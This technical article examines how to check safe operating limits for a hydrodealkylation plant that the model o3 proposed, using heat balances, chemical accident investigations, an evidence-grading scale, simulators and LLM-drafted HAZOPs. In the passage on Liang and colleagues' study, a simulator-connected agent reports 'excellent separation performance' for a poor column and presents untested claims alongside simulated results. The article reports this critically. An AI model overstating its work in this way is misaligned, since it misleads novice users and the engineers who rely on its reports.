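Zeng and colleagues give outside support for one of o3's ranges. They write that its heater range of 827.2 to 975.2 K agrees well with industrial practice, which they give as 773 to 977 K. They cite James Douglas's 1988 textbook on process design and a 2008 master's thesis on steam dealkylation. Steam dealkylation uses steam in place of hydrogen, so its limits may not apply here.

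The upper end of the industrial range, 977 K, is almost exactly 1,300 °F, which Aráujo and colleagues set as the maximum for gas *leaving* the reactor. o3's bound applies to gas *entering* the reactor from the heater. The reaction gives off heat, and at the optimum in the complete plant model it warms the gas from 1,201 °F (923 K) to 1,277 °F (965 K), a rise of 42 K. Gas that entered at 975 K would exceed the outlet limit after warming by less than 3 K. If the 977 K in the comparison is this outlet limit, the apparent agreement comes from comparing temperatures at two different points in the plant.

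Portfolio-Pplus' *Adiabatic plug-flow reactor*, a page on a process technology website, gives a range of 600 to 700 °C (873 to 973 K) for the reactions, at about 35 bar, and explains both temperature limits. Below that range the reaction is too slow, and above it much of the feed is lost to hydrocracking, in which hydrogen breaks larger molecules into light gases.

The lower bound is worse than the upper one. Aráujo and colleagues require at least 894 K at the reactor inlet so that the reaction is fast enough. o3's averaged lower bound is 67 K below that, and all three search methods chose it when maximizing yield per dollar. The simulator converts 75 percent of the toluene at any temperature, so a colder reactor saved fuel in the simulation and made just as much benzene.

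For a gas mixture like the one in the complete plant model, the inlet would have to stay between 894 K and about 935 K, the outlet limit minus the 42 K temperature rise. That range is 41 K wide, compared with 148 K for o3's. Zeng and colleagues' process has less gas to absorb the heat, so its temperature rise is likely to be larger and its range even narrower. A heat balance would give both values.

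The temperature limit also depends on whether the reactor contains a catalyst. The prompt to o3 did not mention one, but o3's overview describes a fixed bed of catalyst. Berliana gives typical conditions of 550 to 650 °C (823 to 923 K) and 30 to 60 atmospheres for hydrodealkylation with chromium-alumina or noble-metal catalysts. If o3 was right about the catalyst, its upper bound is 52 K above this range. Without a catalyst, the bound is near the top of the range for reactors without one if that range ends at 700 °C, but another page from Portfolio-Pplus puts the upper end at 660 °C.

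Published limits need the same scrutiny as those a model proposes. Aráujo and colleagues list the maximum reactor pressure of 500 psi as an active bound, but when they raised the pressure to 520 psi, profit fell by about $29,000 a year. Relaxing an upper bound should never lower the maximum profit, because the original operating point is still allowed. Perhaps the bound was not active in the usual sense, or something else in the model changed with it. An engineer would want to know which explanation is right before copying 500 psi from the paper as the best pressure.

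### What a short description leaves out

A few sentences about feeds and equipment can identify a process, but they seldom include the facts that a particular plant's limits depend on. One such fact is the alloy of the heater tubes, as the fire at Martinez showed. Others concern what is flowing through the plant and what state it is in.

Impurities are a good example because recycling concentrates them. The fresh hydrogen in Aráujo and colleagues' model contains 3 percent methane, but the reaction makes more and most of the gas is recycled, so the mixture entering the reactor is 57 percent methane. Raising the methane in the fresh gas to 8 percent cut the profit by about $44,000 a year and moved the best reactor inlet temperature by 2 K. That shift is small and methane is harmless to the equipment, but a corrosive impurity that built up in the same way could change which alloys are acceptable.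 Catalysts also lose activity over time, and operators commonly raise the temperature to compensate, so a limit that suits a fresh catalyst may be wrong a year later.

Both hydrodealkylation studies choose operating conditions for a plant that is already running steadily, not for one starting up. If operators started Zeng and colleagues' process with both feeds at their normal rates, the reactor would receive equal amounts of hydrogen and toluene until recycled gas arrived. That ratio of 1 is half the best steady value, so a limit on the ratio would need a start-up procedure to go with it.

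Scale and relief capacity (how fast a vessel can vent in an emergency) are harder to judge from a description, because a process that is safe in a laboratory flask can be deadly in a full-sized reactor.

### A limit that only a test could reveal

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive called MCMT. On 19 December 2007 its reactor exploded during the 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traced the explosion to a reaction that the owners probably did not know about.

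The first step of the recipe combined molten sodium with an organic compound in the solvent diglyme. One of T2's owners, a chemist, had developed the recipe from old patents and run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. He never went above 380 °F (193 °C). After the explosion, investigators heated the same recipe in sealed test cells. They observed the intended reaction at about 350 °F. Above 390 °F (199 °C), 10 °F higher than the owner's hottest test, the sodium reacted much more violently with the solvent. The temperature rose by 2,340 °F a minute and the pressure by about 32,000 psi a minute, and the test cells burst.

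In normal production, operators started the cooling at about 360 °F, 30 °F below the temperature at which the second reaction began. The investigators concluded that a loss of cooling was the only credible cause of the accident. The cooling system had no backup, and the procedures in use that day contained no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling.

The missing limit was not in the published literature. CSB searched and found little about making MCMT apart from the patents, and nothing on its reactivity hazards. A language model trained on everything published by 2007 might have produced a warning about hot sodium and an organic solvent, but it could not have supplied the figure of 390 °F from its training data. A current model might well give that figure because the investigation is now public, so its answer would be a poor guide to its performance on an untested recipe.

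The limit also depended on the equipment. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times the volume of the glass reactor. If both had the same shape, the large reactor had about 1/21 as much wall area per litre of contents, and a reactor with a cooling jacket loses most of its heat through the wall. The glass reactor had never needed cooling, but the first full-sized batch got unexpectedly hot, and T2 then added cooling to that step. At batch 42 the company increased the batch size by a third, and CSB found no record of any further analysis.

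The reactor's rupture disc, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, was set at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). T2 had sized it for the hydrogen expected in normal operation. CSB calculated that a disc of the same size set at 75 psig would probably have let the mixture boil and vent during the first reaction, before the second could begin. Lowering the set pressure might have prevented the explosion without any change to the recipe or temperature settings.

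By that December, T2 had made 174 batches in the production reactor without an explosion, although three of the first ten had got hotter than expected. A good operating record can show that the usual conditions are tolerable, but not how far they are from dangerous ones.

### A good source for the wrong hazard

Unlike T2, which had no limit at 390 °F, a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had written limits with an obvious source. A reactor there still exploded in November 2024, killing two workers and seriously injuring three. According to CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the plant's safe operating limits for the reactor were 355 °F and 75 psig, which were the vessel's ratings.

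These numbers had a sound basis as limits on the strength of the steel, but they did not account for the vessel's contents. CSB found that the sugar ingredient began to decompose above 267 °F, while the reactor's normal set point was 300 °F. CSB's *Fatal Batch Reactor Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour Facility* (2025) describes an earlier test of the full mixture, in which the largest release of heat began at 243 °F and the pressure reached 1,509 psig, about 20 times the vessel's rating. On the day of the accident, a vent valve failed closed, the decomposition accelerated, and the emergency relief system was too small to relieve the pressure.

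The checker has to ask where a limit comes from, which hazard it covers, and whether another hazard requires a lower limit. At Louisville, asking only about the source would have produced a satisfactory answer.

The company had once had some of the missing knowledge. Tests in 2012 on another product had shown a rapid rise in temperature and pressure, and the company enlarged the relief systems on two reactors. A form from that time includes an action to update the HAZOP, but the box for its completion is empty. A new team later designed the relief system for the reactor that exploded. The team did not know about the 2012 tests and copied an older reactor for which the plant had no documented design basis. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture.

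### Grading the basis

Since sources differ so much in quality, each bound needs a grade as well as a reference. A simple scale has five grades.

| Grade | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A test or equipment record for this plant | Calorimetry on the plant's own ingredients; the data sheet of the installed heater |
| B | A calculation from plant data that another engineer can repeat | A heat balance with its inputs listed |
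| C | A standard, or published work on a comparable process | The hydrogen ratio of 5 |
| D | Operating history or an experienced engineer's judgement | The 790 °F alarm at Martinez |
| E | A model's statement without a source that anyone can open | o3's "metallurgical limit" of about 1,000 K |

Each grade applies to a bound for a specific hazard. At Louisville, 355 °F deserved an A for the strength of the vessel but no grade for the decomposition of sugar. Grade C also requires a comparable process. The minimum inlet temperature of 894 K qualifies for a C for a reactor without a catalyst at 35 bar, but not for one with a catalyst. The order of C and D is debatable, because years of records from the same heater may be better evidence than a textbook, provided that engineers apply them only to conditions under which the heater has already operated.

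An early design study can use bounds of any grade, including E, as long as the grade stays beside the number. But active bounds should have at least a C before anyone relies on the result. Under that rule, the 827.2 K figure in the yield-per-dollar results would have needed a source immediately, and the search for one would have led to the limit of 894 K.

Bounds used to advise operators need higher grades. A bound that protects people or equipment should be grade A or B. Bounds on product quality and fuel use can be grade C or D, because a mistake there costs money and shows up in the results. For a value in the control or safety system, a plant might reasonably require grade A, or grade B if all the inputs are grade A and a second engineer has repeated the calculation.

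The 975 K upper bound gets an E for all of these uses. The heater's data sheet could raise it to an A as a limit on the tubes, but the reactor's outlet limit would still need its own basis.

A record of the basis should be specific enough for a stranger to check. It should give the exact location of the measurement, the units, the hazard, the document and page, and the conditions under which the bound holds. It should also state whether the number includes an allowance for error. Aráujo and colleagues' optimum leaves the reactor outlet 23 °F below its limit, but in studying imperfect control they assumed the furnace temperature could be off by about 60 °F. An error that large at the inlet could take the outlet over its limit while the operator's screen showed the correct set point.

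### Searching plant documents

Retrieval can do part of this work. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model can then cite a page of the heater's own data sheet, giving the source that a grade E bound lacks.

If the citation is right, the bound should then get the same grade as the document. The most common check, whether the number appears on the cited page, is too weak. In the hydrodealkylation model, 1,150 °F appears twice, as the *minimum* temperature at the reactor inlet and the *maximum* after the quench. A system that confused the two would cite a real page but reverse the limit. Units can cause similar errors. In its 2025 test results, CSB plotted pressure in psia, which includes atmospheric pressure, but gave the vessel's rating in psig, which doesn't. The difference is 14.7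 psi, nearly a fifth of the 75 psig rating.

A page can also be accurate and current but omit the hazard. The Louisville plant had a safety data sheet from its sugar supplier, but the reactivity section contained no warning of decomposition. CSB found another manufacturer's sheet for a similar sugar that did include one. A retrieval system limited to the plant's own files would have returned the sheet without the warning, and the citation would have been accurate. The system could have helped the design team by finding the 2012 tests, but only if somebody had filed them where it could search.

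Models' answers create a further risk once they enter the files. Suppose an engineer puts a model's figure of 975 K into a design report without saying where it came from. A year later, a search for the heater's maximum temperature returns the report, and the next model cites it as a company document. The number now looks like grade A instead of grade E, though no one has tested it. Keeping the grade in the same cell or line as the number makes this less likely.

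When Zeng and colleagues tried retrieval, it left some variables without bounds. They treated this as a shortcoming and suggested that o3's knowledge from training might have an advantage. But they also write that industrial ranges for the drum temperatures and the pressure drop are not readily available in the literature. If the documents they used contained no such ranges, leaving those bounds blank was correct, and o3's complete set of numbers was less trustworthy. They don't report how many documents they used or how many bounds were missing, so it is unclear whether retrieval missed ranges that were in the documents or had none to find.

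A plant can run a more informative trial on its own records, using a process whose limits engineers have already approved. The testers remove the final table of limits, leave in the underlying tests, calculations and data sheets, and ask the system to reconstruct the table. They then count how many of the approved limits it found and how many of its citations support the number, the variable and the direction of the limit. They should also remove every source for a few of the variables to see whether the system leaves those limits blank or fills them in.

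## Testing bounds by heat balance and in a simulator

An engineer can test a temperature bound in a few minutes with a heat balance, which adds up the energy entering and leaving a piece of equipment. For the hydrodealkylation reactor, the balance shows that the heater's upper bound of 975 K is too high. A simulator does the same arithmetic for the whole process, but it can test a bound only against effects that its equations include.

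### A heat balance on the reactor

o3's overview had the gas leaving the reactor slightly cooler than it entered. Because the reaction gives off heat and the reactor in the prompt exchanges none with its surroundings, the gas must leave hotter. The difference is the adiabatic temperature rise, the temperature that a reacting stream gains when nothing removes heat from it:

Δ*T* = *n* × (−Δ*H*) / *C*

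Here *n* is the toluene reacting each second, Δ*H* is the heat of reaction per mole (negative when the reaction gives off heat), and *C* is the power needed to warm the whole stream by one kelvin.

The flows come from Ghouse's *HDA Flowsheet Simulation and Optimization*, a tutorial for IDAES, the simulator used in the o3 study. The tutorial uses the same feeds, conversion (75 percent) and purge (20 percent). With the first drum at 325 K, 2.03 mol/s of gas enters the reactor. Toluene makes up 15.4 percent of this gas, or 0.3125 mol/s, and 0.234 mol/s of it reacts. The heater's temperature doesn't change these flows, because the conversion is fixed. The table combines the flows leaving the reactor with rounded heat capacities at about 1,000 K from standard tables.

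| Gas leaving the reactor | Flow (mol/s) | Heat capacity (J/mol·K) | Contribution to *C* (W/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1.272 | 72 | 92 |
| Benzene | 0.354 | 210 | 74 |
| Toluene | 0.078 | 265 | 21 |
| Hydrogen | 0.328 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 2.032 | | 197 |

Zeng and colleagues give the heat of reaction as −108 kJ/mol. At that value the reaction releases 25.3 kW and warms the gas by about 128 K, so gas that enters at 975 K would leave at about 1,103 K.

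The tutorial's simulation shows an even larger rise of 172 K, with gas entering the reactor at 600 K and leaving at 771.86 K. Cooler gas takes less energy to warm, so the same 25.3 kW raises its temperature further.

### Two heats of reaction

The figure of −108 kJ/mol is probably wrong. A heat of reaction can be worked out from heats of formation, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements. At 25 °C these are about +83 kJ/mol for benzene, −75 for methane, +50 for toluene and zero for hydrogen. Subtracting the reactants from the products gives

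83 − 75 − 50 = −42 kJ/mol.

If the signs for benzene and toluene are reversed, the sum becomes

−83 − 75 + 50 = −108 kJ/mol.

Zeng and colleagues give no source for their figure, but a sign error in the heats of formation of the two aromatics would explain it exactly. The tutorial's simulation seems to contain the same error. With a heat of reaction of −42 kJ/mol, the temperature would rise by 172 K only if the whole stream absorbed 57 W/K, but the methane alone absorbs more than 70 W/K.

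The complete plant model described earlier provides an independent check. Its reactor warmed the gas by 42 K, which corresponds to a heat of reaction of about −48 kJ/mol if nearly all of the 37.8 mol/s of toluene reacts. At −108 kJ/mol, the gas would have warmed by more than 90 K. The −48 kJ/mol estimate is slightly larger in magnitude than −42 kJ/mol because the heat of reaction changes with temperature and is about −50 kJ/mol at the reactor's temperature.

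At −50 kJ/mol, the gas in Zeng and colleagues' process warms by about 60 K, so gas entering at 975 K leaves at about 1,035 K. At −42 kJ/mol, it leaves at 1,025 K. All three values put the outlet above 1,000 K, the only metal limit that o3 mentioned. o3 gave that limit for the heater tubes, so it doesn't show what the reactor vessel can withstand. But the overview contains no limit for the vessel, which would be hotter than the gas in the heater.

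This error more than doubles the temperature rise, but someone reviewing the study's costs would have no reason to question it. It adds about 15 kW to the cooling in the first drum, which costs roughly $10,000 a year at the study's prices, or less than 2 percent of the lowest operating cost.

### Working back to an inlet limit

The heat balance can also convert an outlet limit into an inlet limit. Aráujo and colleagues' maximum for the reactor outlet is 978 K. Subtracting 60 K gives a maximum inlet temperature of about 918 K, which is 57 K below o3's upper bound. Their minimum inlet temperature is 894 K, so the permissible range is only 24 K wide. The new maximum rates at most a C on the evidence scale introduced earlier, because it depends on a published limit for a comparable reactor.

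The wrong heat of reaction would have given a maximum of about 850 K, which is below the minimum. An engineer who trusted this seemingly cautious limit would conclude that the process could not run and might abandon a workable design.

Even the 24 K range may be too narrow to use. If the furnace error is about 33 K, as Aráujo and colleagues assumed, the set point could be no higher than 885 K, which is below the minimum. The designer would need tighter control, a lower conversion or more gas to absorb the heat. Feeding enough hydrogen to meet the minimum ratio of 5 would also help, because the extra gas would cut the temperature rise to roughly 50 K.

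### What convergence shows

Ghouse's tutorial also optimizes the process, with the heater limited to between 500 and 600 K. This range doesn't overlap with o3's averaged range, which starts at 827 K. The simulator converged in both ranges. In the tutorial, the optimum was 500 K, the lower bound, and the yearly operating cost fell from about $419,000 to $313,000. The simulated process still met its targets for benzene flow and purity.

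A real reactor at 500 K, almost 400 K below the minimum for a reasonable reaction rate, would make hardly any benzene. In the tutorial, as Ghouse states plainly, the reactor's temperature has no effect on the yield. That is a sensible simplification in a lesson on building a simulation, and the tutorial doesn't present 500 K as a temperature for a real plant. (Its optimized reactor isn't adiabatic either. Ghouse fixed the outlet at 600 K, and the simulation removed 13.8 kW to hold it there.)

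A converged solution satisfies the model's equations to within a small tolerance, including conservation of mass and energy if the model contains them. A reactor may still be unable to achieve the specified conversion.

A failure to converge also does not show that a bound is unsafe. A recycle loop needs a starting guess, and a poor one can keep the solver from converging even when the plant would work. Ghouse's code switches to a second method when the first fails to initialize a unit. An agent that narrows a bound until the simulation converges may therefore be fitting the bound to the starting guess.

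To maximize yield in the o3 study, the language model chose 975.0 K for the heater, grid search chose 958.8 K and IPOPT chose 857.5 K. These choices could differ by more than 100 K because the heater's temperature has no effect on yield in the simulation. Hotter gas reacts faster in a real reactor, so o3's choice was chemically reasonable, but the simulation didn't support it.

The yields count recycled benzene more than once, and they also differ more than they should. Of the four variables, only the temperature of the first drum affects the flow of benzene at the reactor, and all three methods set that temperature within 0.1 K of the same value. Their yields should have been almost identical, but the highest was 12 percent above the lowest. The recycle loop may not have settled fully in some of the runs. An engineer could test this by checking whether the benzene made in the reactor equals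 the benzene leaving the process.

### A procedure for testing bounds

A simulator is still the best tool for many bounds, provided that the engineer first works out which ones it can test:

1. Start from the list of what each limit guards against.
2. Check that the model contains that effect. If it doesn't, add it or test the limit another way.
3. Run the model at every corner of the proposed ranges.
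4. Repeat the worst corners with different values for anything uncertain.
5. Simulate upsets with a model that follows changes over time.
6. Compare the model with measurements from the plant.

The table applies the first two steps to the hydrodealkylation simulator.

| Limit | What it guards against | Is the effect in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Heater outlet, maximum | Overheated tubes | No |
| Reactor inlet, minimum | A reaction that is too slow | No |
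| Reactor outlet, maximum | Feed lost to side reactions, damage to the vessel | Only the temperature |
| Hydrogen ratio, minimum | Coke | Only the ratio |
| Second drum pressure, minimum | Air leaking in | Only the pressure |
| First drum temperature, maximum | Benzene lost with the purged gas | Yes |

The simulator alone can test the last limit. In the tutorial's starting case, 42 percent of the benzene leaving the reactor goes into the vapour from the first drum. Four fifths of that returns to the reactor, and the purge removes the rest, which is about 13 percent of the benzene that the process makes. An engineer could choose an acceptable loss and use the simulator to find the drum temperature that causes it.

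For the three limits in the middle, the simulator calculates the quantity, but the engineer has to supply the limit. The first two limits need additional equations. Replacing the fixed conversion with a reaction-rate equation would make the simulated reactor produce less benzene when cold, and adding a model of the heater would give the temperature of the tube metal.

Running all 16 corners, the combinations of lower and upper bounds, would take about a minute at the speed of the grid search. The reactor outlet is hottest at the corner with the hottest heater and the coldest first drum, because a colder drum condenses more benzene and leaves less in the recycled gas to absorb heat. With the flows from the tutorial's optimum, where the drum is at 302 K, the temperature rises by about 64 K across the reactor. If the drum condensed nothing, the extra benzene in the recycled gas would limit the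 rise to about 33 K. Gas entering at 975 K would therefore leave at between 1,008 and 1,039 K. Running a few hundred random points inside the ranges takes less than half an hour and may find a worst case that isn't at a corner.

The heat of reaction and the conversion are the uncertain values that matter most here. At 90 percent conversion instead of 75, the temperature rise would be nearly 70 K and the maximum inlet temperature would fall to about 910 K. Because conversion also tends to increase with temperature, varying conversion and inlet temperature separately would understate the rise, so the engineer should test a high conversion together with a hot inlet.

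**Upsets.** IDAES solved this process at steady state, with the recycle compressor always running. If the compressor stops while both feeds continue, the flow through the heater and reactor drops to less than a third of normal, and most of the methane that absorbed the heat is gone. If 75 percent of the toluene still reacts, the temperature rise is about 130 K, more than twice the normal figure. Gas entering at 918 K would leave at almost 1,050 K. The heater would also overheat the smaller flow unless something cut its fuel. A hand calculation can estimate the temperature rise, but only a dynamic model, which follows the plant through time, can show whether the metal gets too hot in thirty seconds or in twenty minutes. That time determines whether an operator can respond or the plant needs an automatic trip.

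**Plant data.** The simplest test of the reactor model needs only two thermometers, one at each end of the reactor. A measured rise of 60 K against a predicted 128 K would expose the wrong heat of reaction at once. The engineer should test the model on data that nobody used to adjust it, and include periods when the feed or production rate changed. Even good agreement covers only the conditions in the data. (If engineers keep a simulator matched to one plant in this way, it becomes a digital twin, which can also test actions before operators take them.)

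### Can a simulator check a novice's work?

Some developers expect the simulator to do much of this checking. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 to AVEVA Process Simulation, a commercial simulator. They argue that the simulator provides "automatic validation for novice users" because it enforces physical laws, and that experienced engineers can add their own judgement.

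In one test, an agent using a simulator had to raise the purity of methanol from a distillation column above 95 percent by changing the reflux ratio, which sets how much of the condensed product returns to the column. A ratio of 1.2 gave a purity of only 91.5 percent, so the agent tried again. It settled on 1.45, which gave 95.1 percent but needed about 6 percent more heating in the simulation. A language model working from memory could have proposed a plausible but wrong ratio, with no simulator result to show the error.

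A simulator could also have corrected o3. Any simulation of the hydrodealkylation process calculates the reactor's outlet temperature, and a novice who looked at it would have seen that the overview was wrong. But no agent in Zeng and colleagues' system was assigned to compare the overview with the simulated temperatures.

In a second, less encouraging test, Liang and colleagues posed as an inexperienced user and asked the agent to build a column to separate 10 kg/s of water and methanol. The feed contained about 6.4 kg/s of methanol, but the agent tried to set the methanol product flow to 5 kg/s. The simulator calculates that flow itself, so the setting had no effect. The agent didn't detect this, and the simulation still solved.

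In the final result, the water leaving the bottom of the column was only 89.68 percent pure. A mass balance on the published figures shows that about 0.7 kg/s of methanol, or 11 percent of the supply, left with it. The agent reported "excellent separation performance" and put a tick beside its mass balance. The balance was correct, but a correct mass balance doesn't show that the column separates methanol from water well.

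The agent made other claims without testing them in the simulator. It called the feed position optimal without trying another. It also predicted energy savings of 15 to 25 percent from using the hot product to warm the feed, while Liang and colleagues consider 2 to 5 percent more reasonable. These claims appeared in the same answers as simulated results, and a novice would have had trouble telling the two apart.

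Liang and colleagues conclude that expert oversight is still necessary, and their method depended on it. A person had to switch the column to its rigorous calculation because that step often causes convergence problems, which the researchers expected an experienced engineer to resolve.

The claim of automatic validation is therefore true only in a narrow sense. If the agent copies a flow or a heating requirement from a converged simulation, a novice can trust that the number satisfies the model's equations. The simulator doesn't check whether the target was sensible or whether the model suits the question. Neither case study set a safe operating limit. A novice can still protect themselves to some extent by asking which simulation run produced each number and treating any number that can't be traced to a run as a guess.

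### Simulators as checks in other agent systems

*CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, puts more checks around the simulator. It divides the work of building a simulation among seven language-model roles. Between the stages, ordinary software checks that the streams connect properly, the chosen physical properties suit the equipment, and the number of fixed values is right. It then builds the model in IDAES and solves it. If a check fails, the system tries a limited number of repairs and then stops.

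The system completed 75 of 82 test cases (91.5 percent), a good result for building simulations from written requests and process diagrams. Without repair, the success rate fell to 18.3 percent. A case counts as a success when it passes every check and the solver finishes, so the success rate doesn't measure how many of the simulated plants could operate safely.

In their hydrodealkylation example, the request included a heater but no temperature. The system set the heater to 600 K and the conversion to 75 percent, as in the IDAES tutorial. That temperature was almost 300 K too low for the reaction, but the checks reported no errors or warnings. The solver then returned the status "optimal", which here means only that it solved the equations, since nobody had asked for an optimization.

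The record of that run labels the 600 K figure "ChE-agent/DoF-validated", where ChE stands for chemical engineering and DoF for degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model proposed the value and that it passed the degrees-of-freedom check. That check counts the fixed values and looks for conflicts among them, so 1,600 K could have passed too. Someone who found the label in a project file could easily think a chemical engineer had validated the temperature, though it would still get an E as a limit on the reactor.

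Another example, a desalination process, has a better record of its bounds. The optimizer chose a heater temperature of 363.15 K (90 °C) and a pump pressure of 1,000,000 Pa, both exactly at their upper bounds. The record attributes the temperature bound to an official example for the simulation software. A checker can and should look up that example, because the bound determined the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each simulated process matched a reference design, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CRAFTS scored 0.782 for the connections between pieces of equipment. They also rebuilt several earlier systems for comparison. Their version of the text-to-simulation system by Tian and colleagues completed 68.3 percent of the cases but scored only 0.293 for connections. It used a different language model and simulator from the original, so the figures are weak evidence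 of how good the original is. Some mismatches may also be acceptable alternative designs. Even so, a system that gets most of its simulations to run can still connect the equipment very differently from how the engineer intended.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Automating Sustainable Operational Decision-Making* (Pajak, Bahamdan and colleagues, Imperial College London, 2025) used HYSYS to check a decision that agents had already made. The case study was a network of four plants that separate oil, gas and water. An optimizer first used a simplified model to find operating points that traded cost against emissions. Two agents debated which point to choose, one arguing for lower costs and the other for lower emissions, and a third picked the winner based on the quality of the arguments. An agent then simulated the chosen point in HYSYS to calculate its power consumption and operating cost.

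The workflow finished in every trial and took an average of 79.2 seconds over ten runs. The first stage included the design capacities of the plants and pipelines, so if those figures were right, the agents could not choose a flow above them in the debate. A detailed simulation is a useful check on a simplified one, but Pajak and colleagues used HYSYS to check cost and emissions, and they don't report how far its results differed from the simplified model's. They also ran HYSYS after the agents had chosen. For a safety limit, the detailed simulation would have to come before the choice, with a rule for rejecting any operating point that failed.

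## Review by engineers

The heat balance that showed o3's 975 K to be too high takes a few minutes, but somebody has to think of doing it. A reviewer has to know which calculation to try, which document to open and which hazards the list leaves out. Hardly anyone knows all of this for every variable in a plant, so reviewing a list of bounds starts with deciding which engineer should check which bound.

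### Matching reviewers to bounds

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: knowledge of how the system works, knowledge of standards, experience of how equipment fails in service, understanding of the particular setting, and judgement about risk. A specialist is typically strong in some of these and weak in others. The table similarly divides the hydrodealkylation process among five reviewers.

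| Reviewer | Bounds to review | A question this person is likely to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Drum temperatures, pressure drop, hydrogen ratio | Do the material and energy balances allow this value? |
| Reaction-hazard specialist | Reactor inlet and outlet temperatures | What else could react if it got hotter, and how much heat would that release? |
| Materials engineer | Heater and reactor outlet temperatures | How hot is the metal when the gas is this hot, and how long will it last? |
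| Control engineer | Alarm settings and trip points | How wrong could the sensor be, and how fast does the reading rise? |
| Operator | Every limit that a person has to act on | Can one person on a night shift do this in time? |

Several of these engineers will need to set a maximum temperature for the gas between the heater and the reactor, and their limits will probably differ. If the reaction-hazard specialist calculates 918 K and the materials engineer 950 K, the plant should use 918 K. The limits address different hazards, and an average would exceed the reaction-hazard limit. The file should include both, because better tubes would raise only the materials limit.

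Operators are easy to leave out of a review because they rarely calculate limits. But at Martinez, an operator might have been the first to object that the new alarm left too little time to respond.

### "More temperature" at the reactor inlet

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) brings together a team that typically has at least five members, including process engineers, operators and safety professionals, according to Alhadiyah of Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2022 paper on adapting the method to machine learning, lists four steps: define the scope and form the team, divide the system into elements, consider how each operating parameter could deviate, and identify the hazards, causes and remedies.

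The team produces the deviations by applying every relevant guide word, such as "more", "less" or "no", to every property of each part of the plant (Refining India, 2025). Applying "more" to temperature at the reactor inlet gives the line below. The causes and safeguards are for an imaginary plant, and the 918 K comes from the heat balance and a published outlet limit.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
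| Deviation | Gas enters the reactor above 918 K |
| Causes | The heater's fuel valve sticks open; the temperature sensor reads low; the recycle compressor stops; somebody enters 975 K as the set point |
| Consequences | The reactor outlet passes 978 K; more of the feed breaks down into light gases, which releases more heat; coke forms; the vessel wall weakens |
| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm at the inlet; separate alarm at the outlet; trip that cuts the fuel |
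| Action | Control engineer to confirm that the alarms and the trip do not share a sensor with the heater's controls |

The team can use the line to check the limit as well as the equipment. If the limit were 975 K, gas would leave the reactor at about 1,035 K in normal operation, so the consequences would begin well within the permitted range. The team would then reject the limit.

The team would then take the causes one at a time. If the sensor that controls the heater reads 40 K low, the control system adds fuel until the screen shows the right temperature, and an alarm on the same sensor does not sound. The separate alarm at the outlet would still work. A stopped compressor is harder to protect against, because the temperature rise across the reactor grows to about 130 K. To keep the outlet below 978 K, the inlet would have to stay below 848 K, but the reaction needs at least 894 K, so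 no inlet limit can protect against that cause. The team would have to ask for another safeguard, such as a trip that cuts the fuel and the toluene feed when the recycle flow fails.

A HAZOP team usually assigns such calculations to a named person to do after the meeting. At the next line, "less temperature", the team would ask the same kind of questions about o3's lower bound of 827 K.

### HAZOPs drafted by language models

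A HAZOP of a whole plant can run to hundreds of lines, and several groups have tried using a language model to write the first draft. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

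The gap between those figures matters to reviewers because a scenario can name the right equipment and use the right terms, yet link a cause to a consequence it could not produce. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its valid share lay within the reported range, a reviewer would keep between 7 and 13 of them and have to recognise more than 20 as wrong. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which are instructions for people to follow, and offered little variety in other kinds of protection. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the share of valid scenarios has probably risen, but reviewers will still need to check polished drafts just as carefully.

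Earlier results were similarly mixed. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, questioned ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. According to Siddique, 64 percent of the responses contained useful information. Siddique also cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed, and another in which models were adequate at suggesting hazards but had difficulty with numerical risk assessment. The numerical weakness is more worrying for operating limits.

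The share of a model's scenarios that are valid reflects only the scenarios it wrote. Finding what it missed requires a list made without the model, or reviewers who know the system well. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, asked experts on a portable water production system to judge coverage as well as accuracy. Models can also miss patterns in finished studies. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) reports that generative AI had trouble identifying trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses and putting those trends in context.

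The time saved is easy to overstate because engineers must review the output. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) produced about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, as a draft for experts to review. At three minutes per row, a team of five would need ten hours of meetings, or 50 hours of staff time, to review them. The net saving is the time the team would have spent writing the rows, minus the time it spends on bad ones. Liang and Sin give no figure for either, and they had few industrial HAZOPs for comparison. Gavin Halse, a chemical engineer writing for instrumentation.co.za, describes colleagues who believed that correcting poor AI output took longer than doing the job properly from the start.

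### Automation bias and anchoring

Seeing a machine's answer may bias a reviewer's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and discount evidence against it. For example, an engineer might approve a proposed limit of 975 K because the system produced it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay near the first number seen, as when an engineer feels that 975 K is a bit high and lowers it to 960 K without calculating anything.

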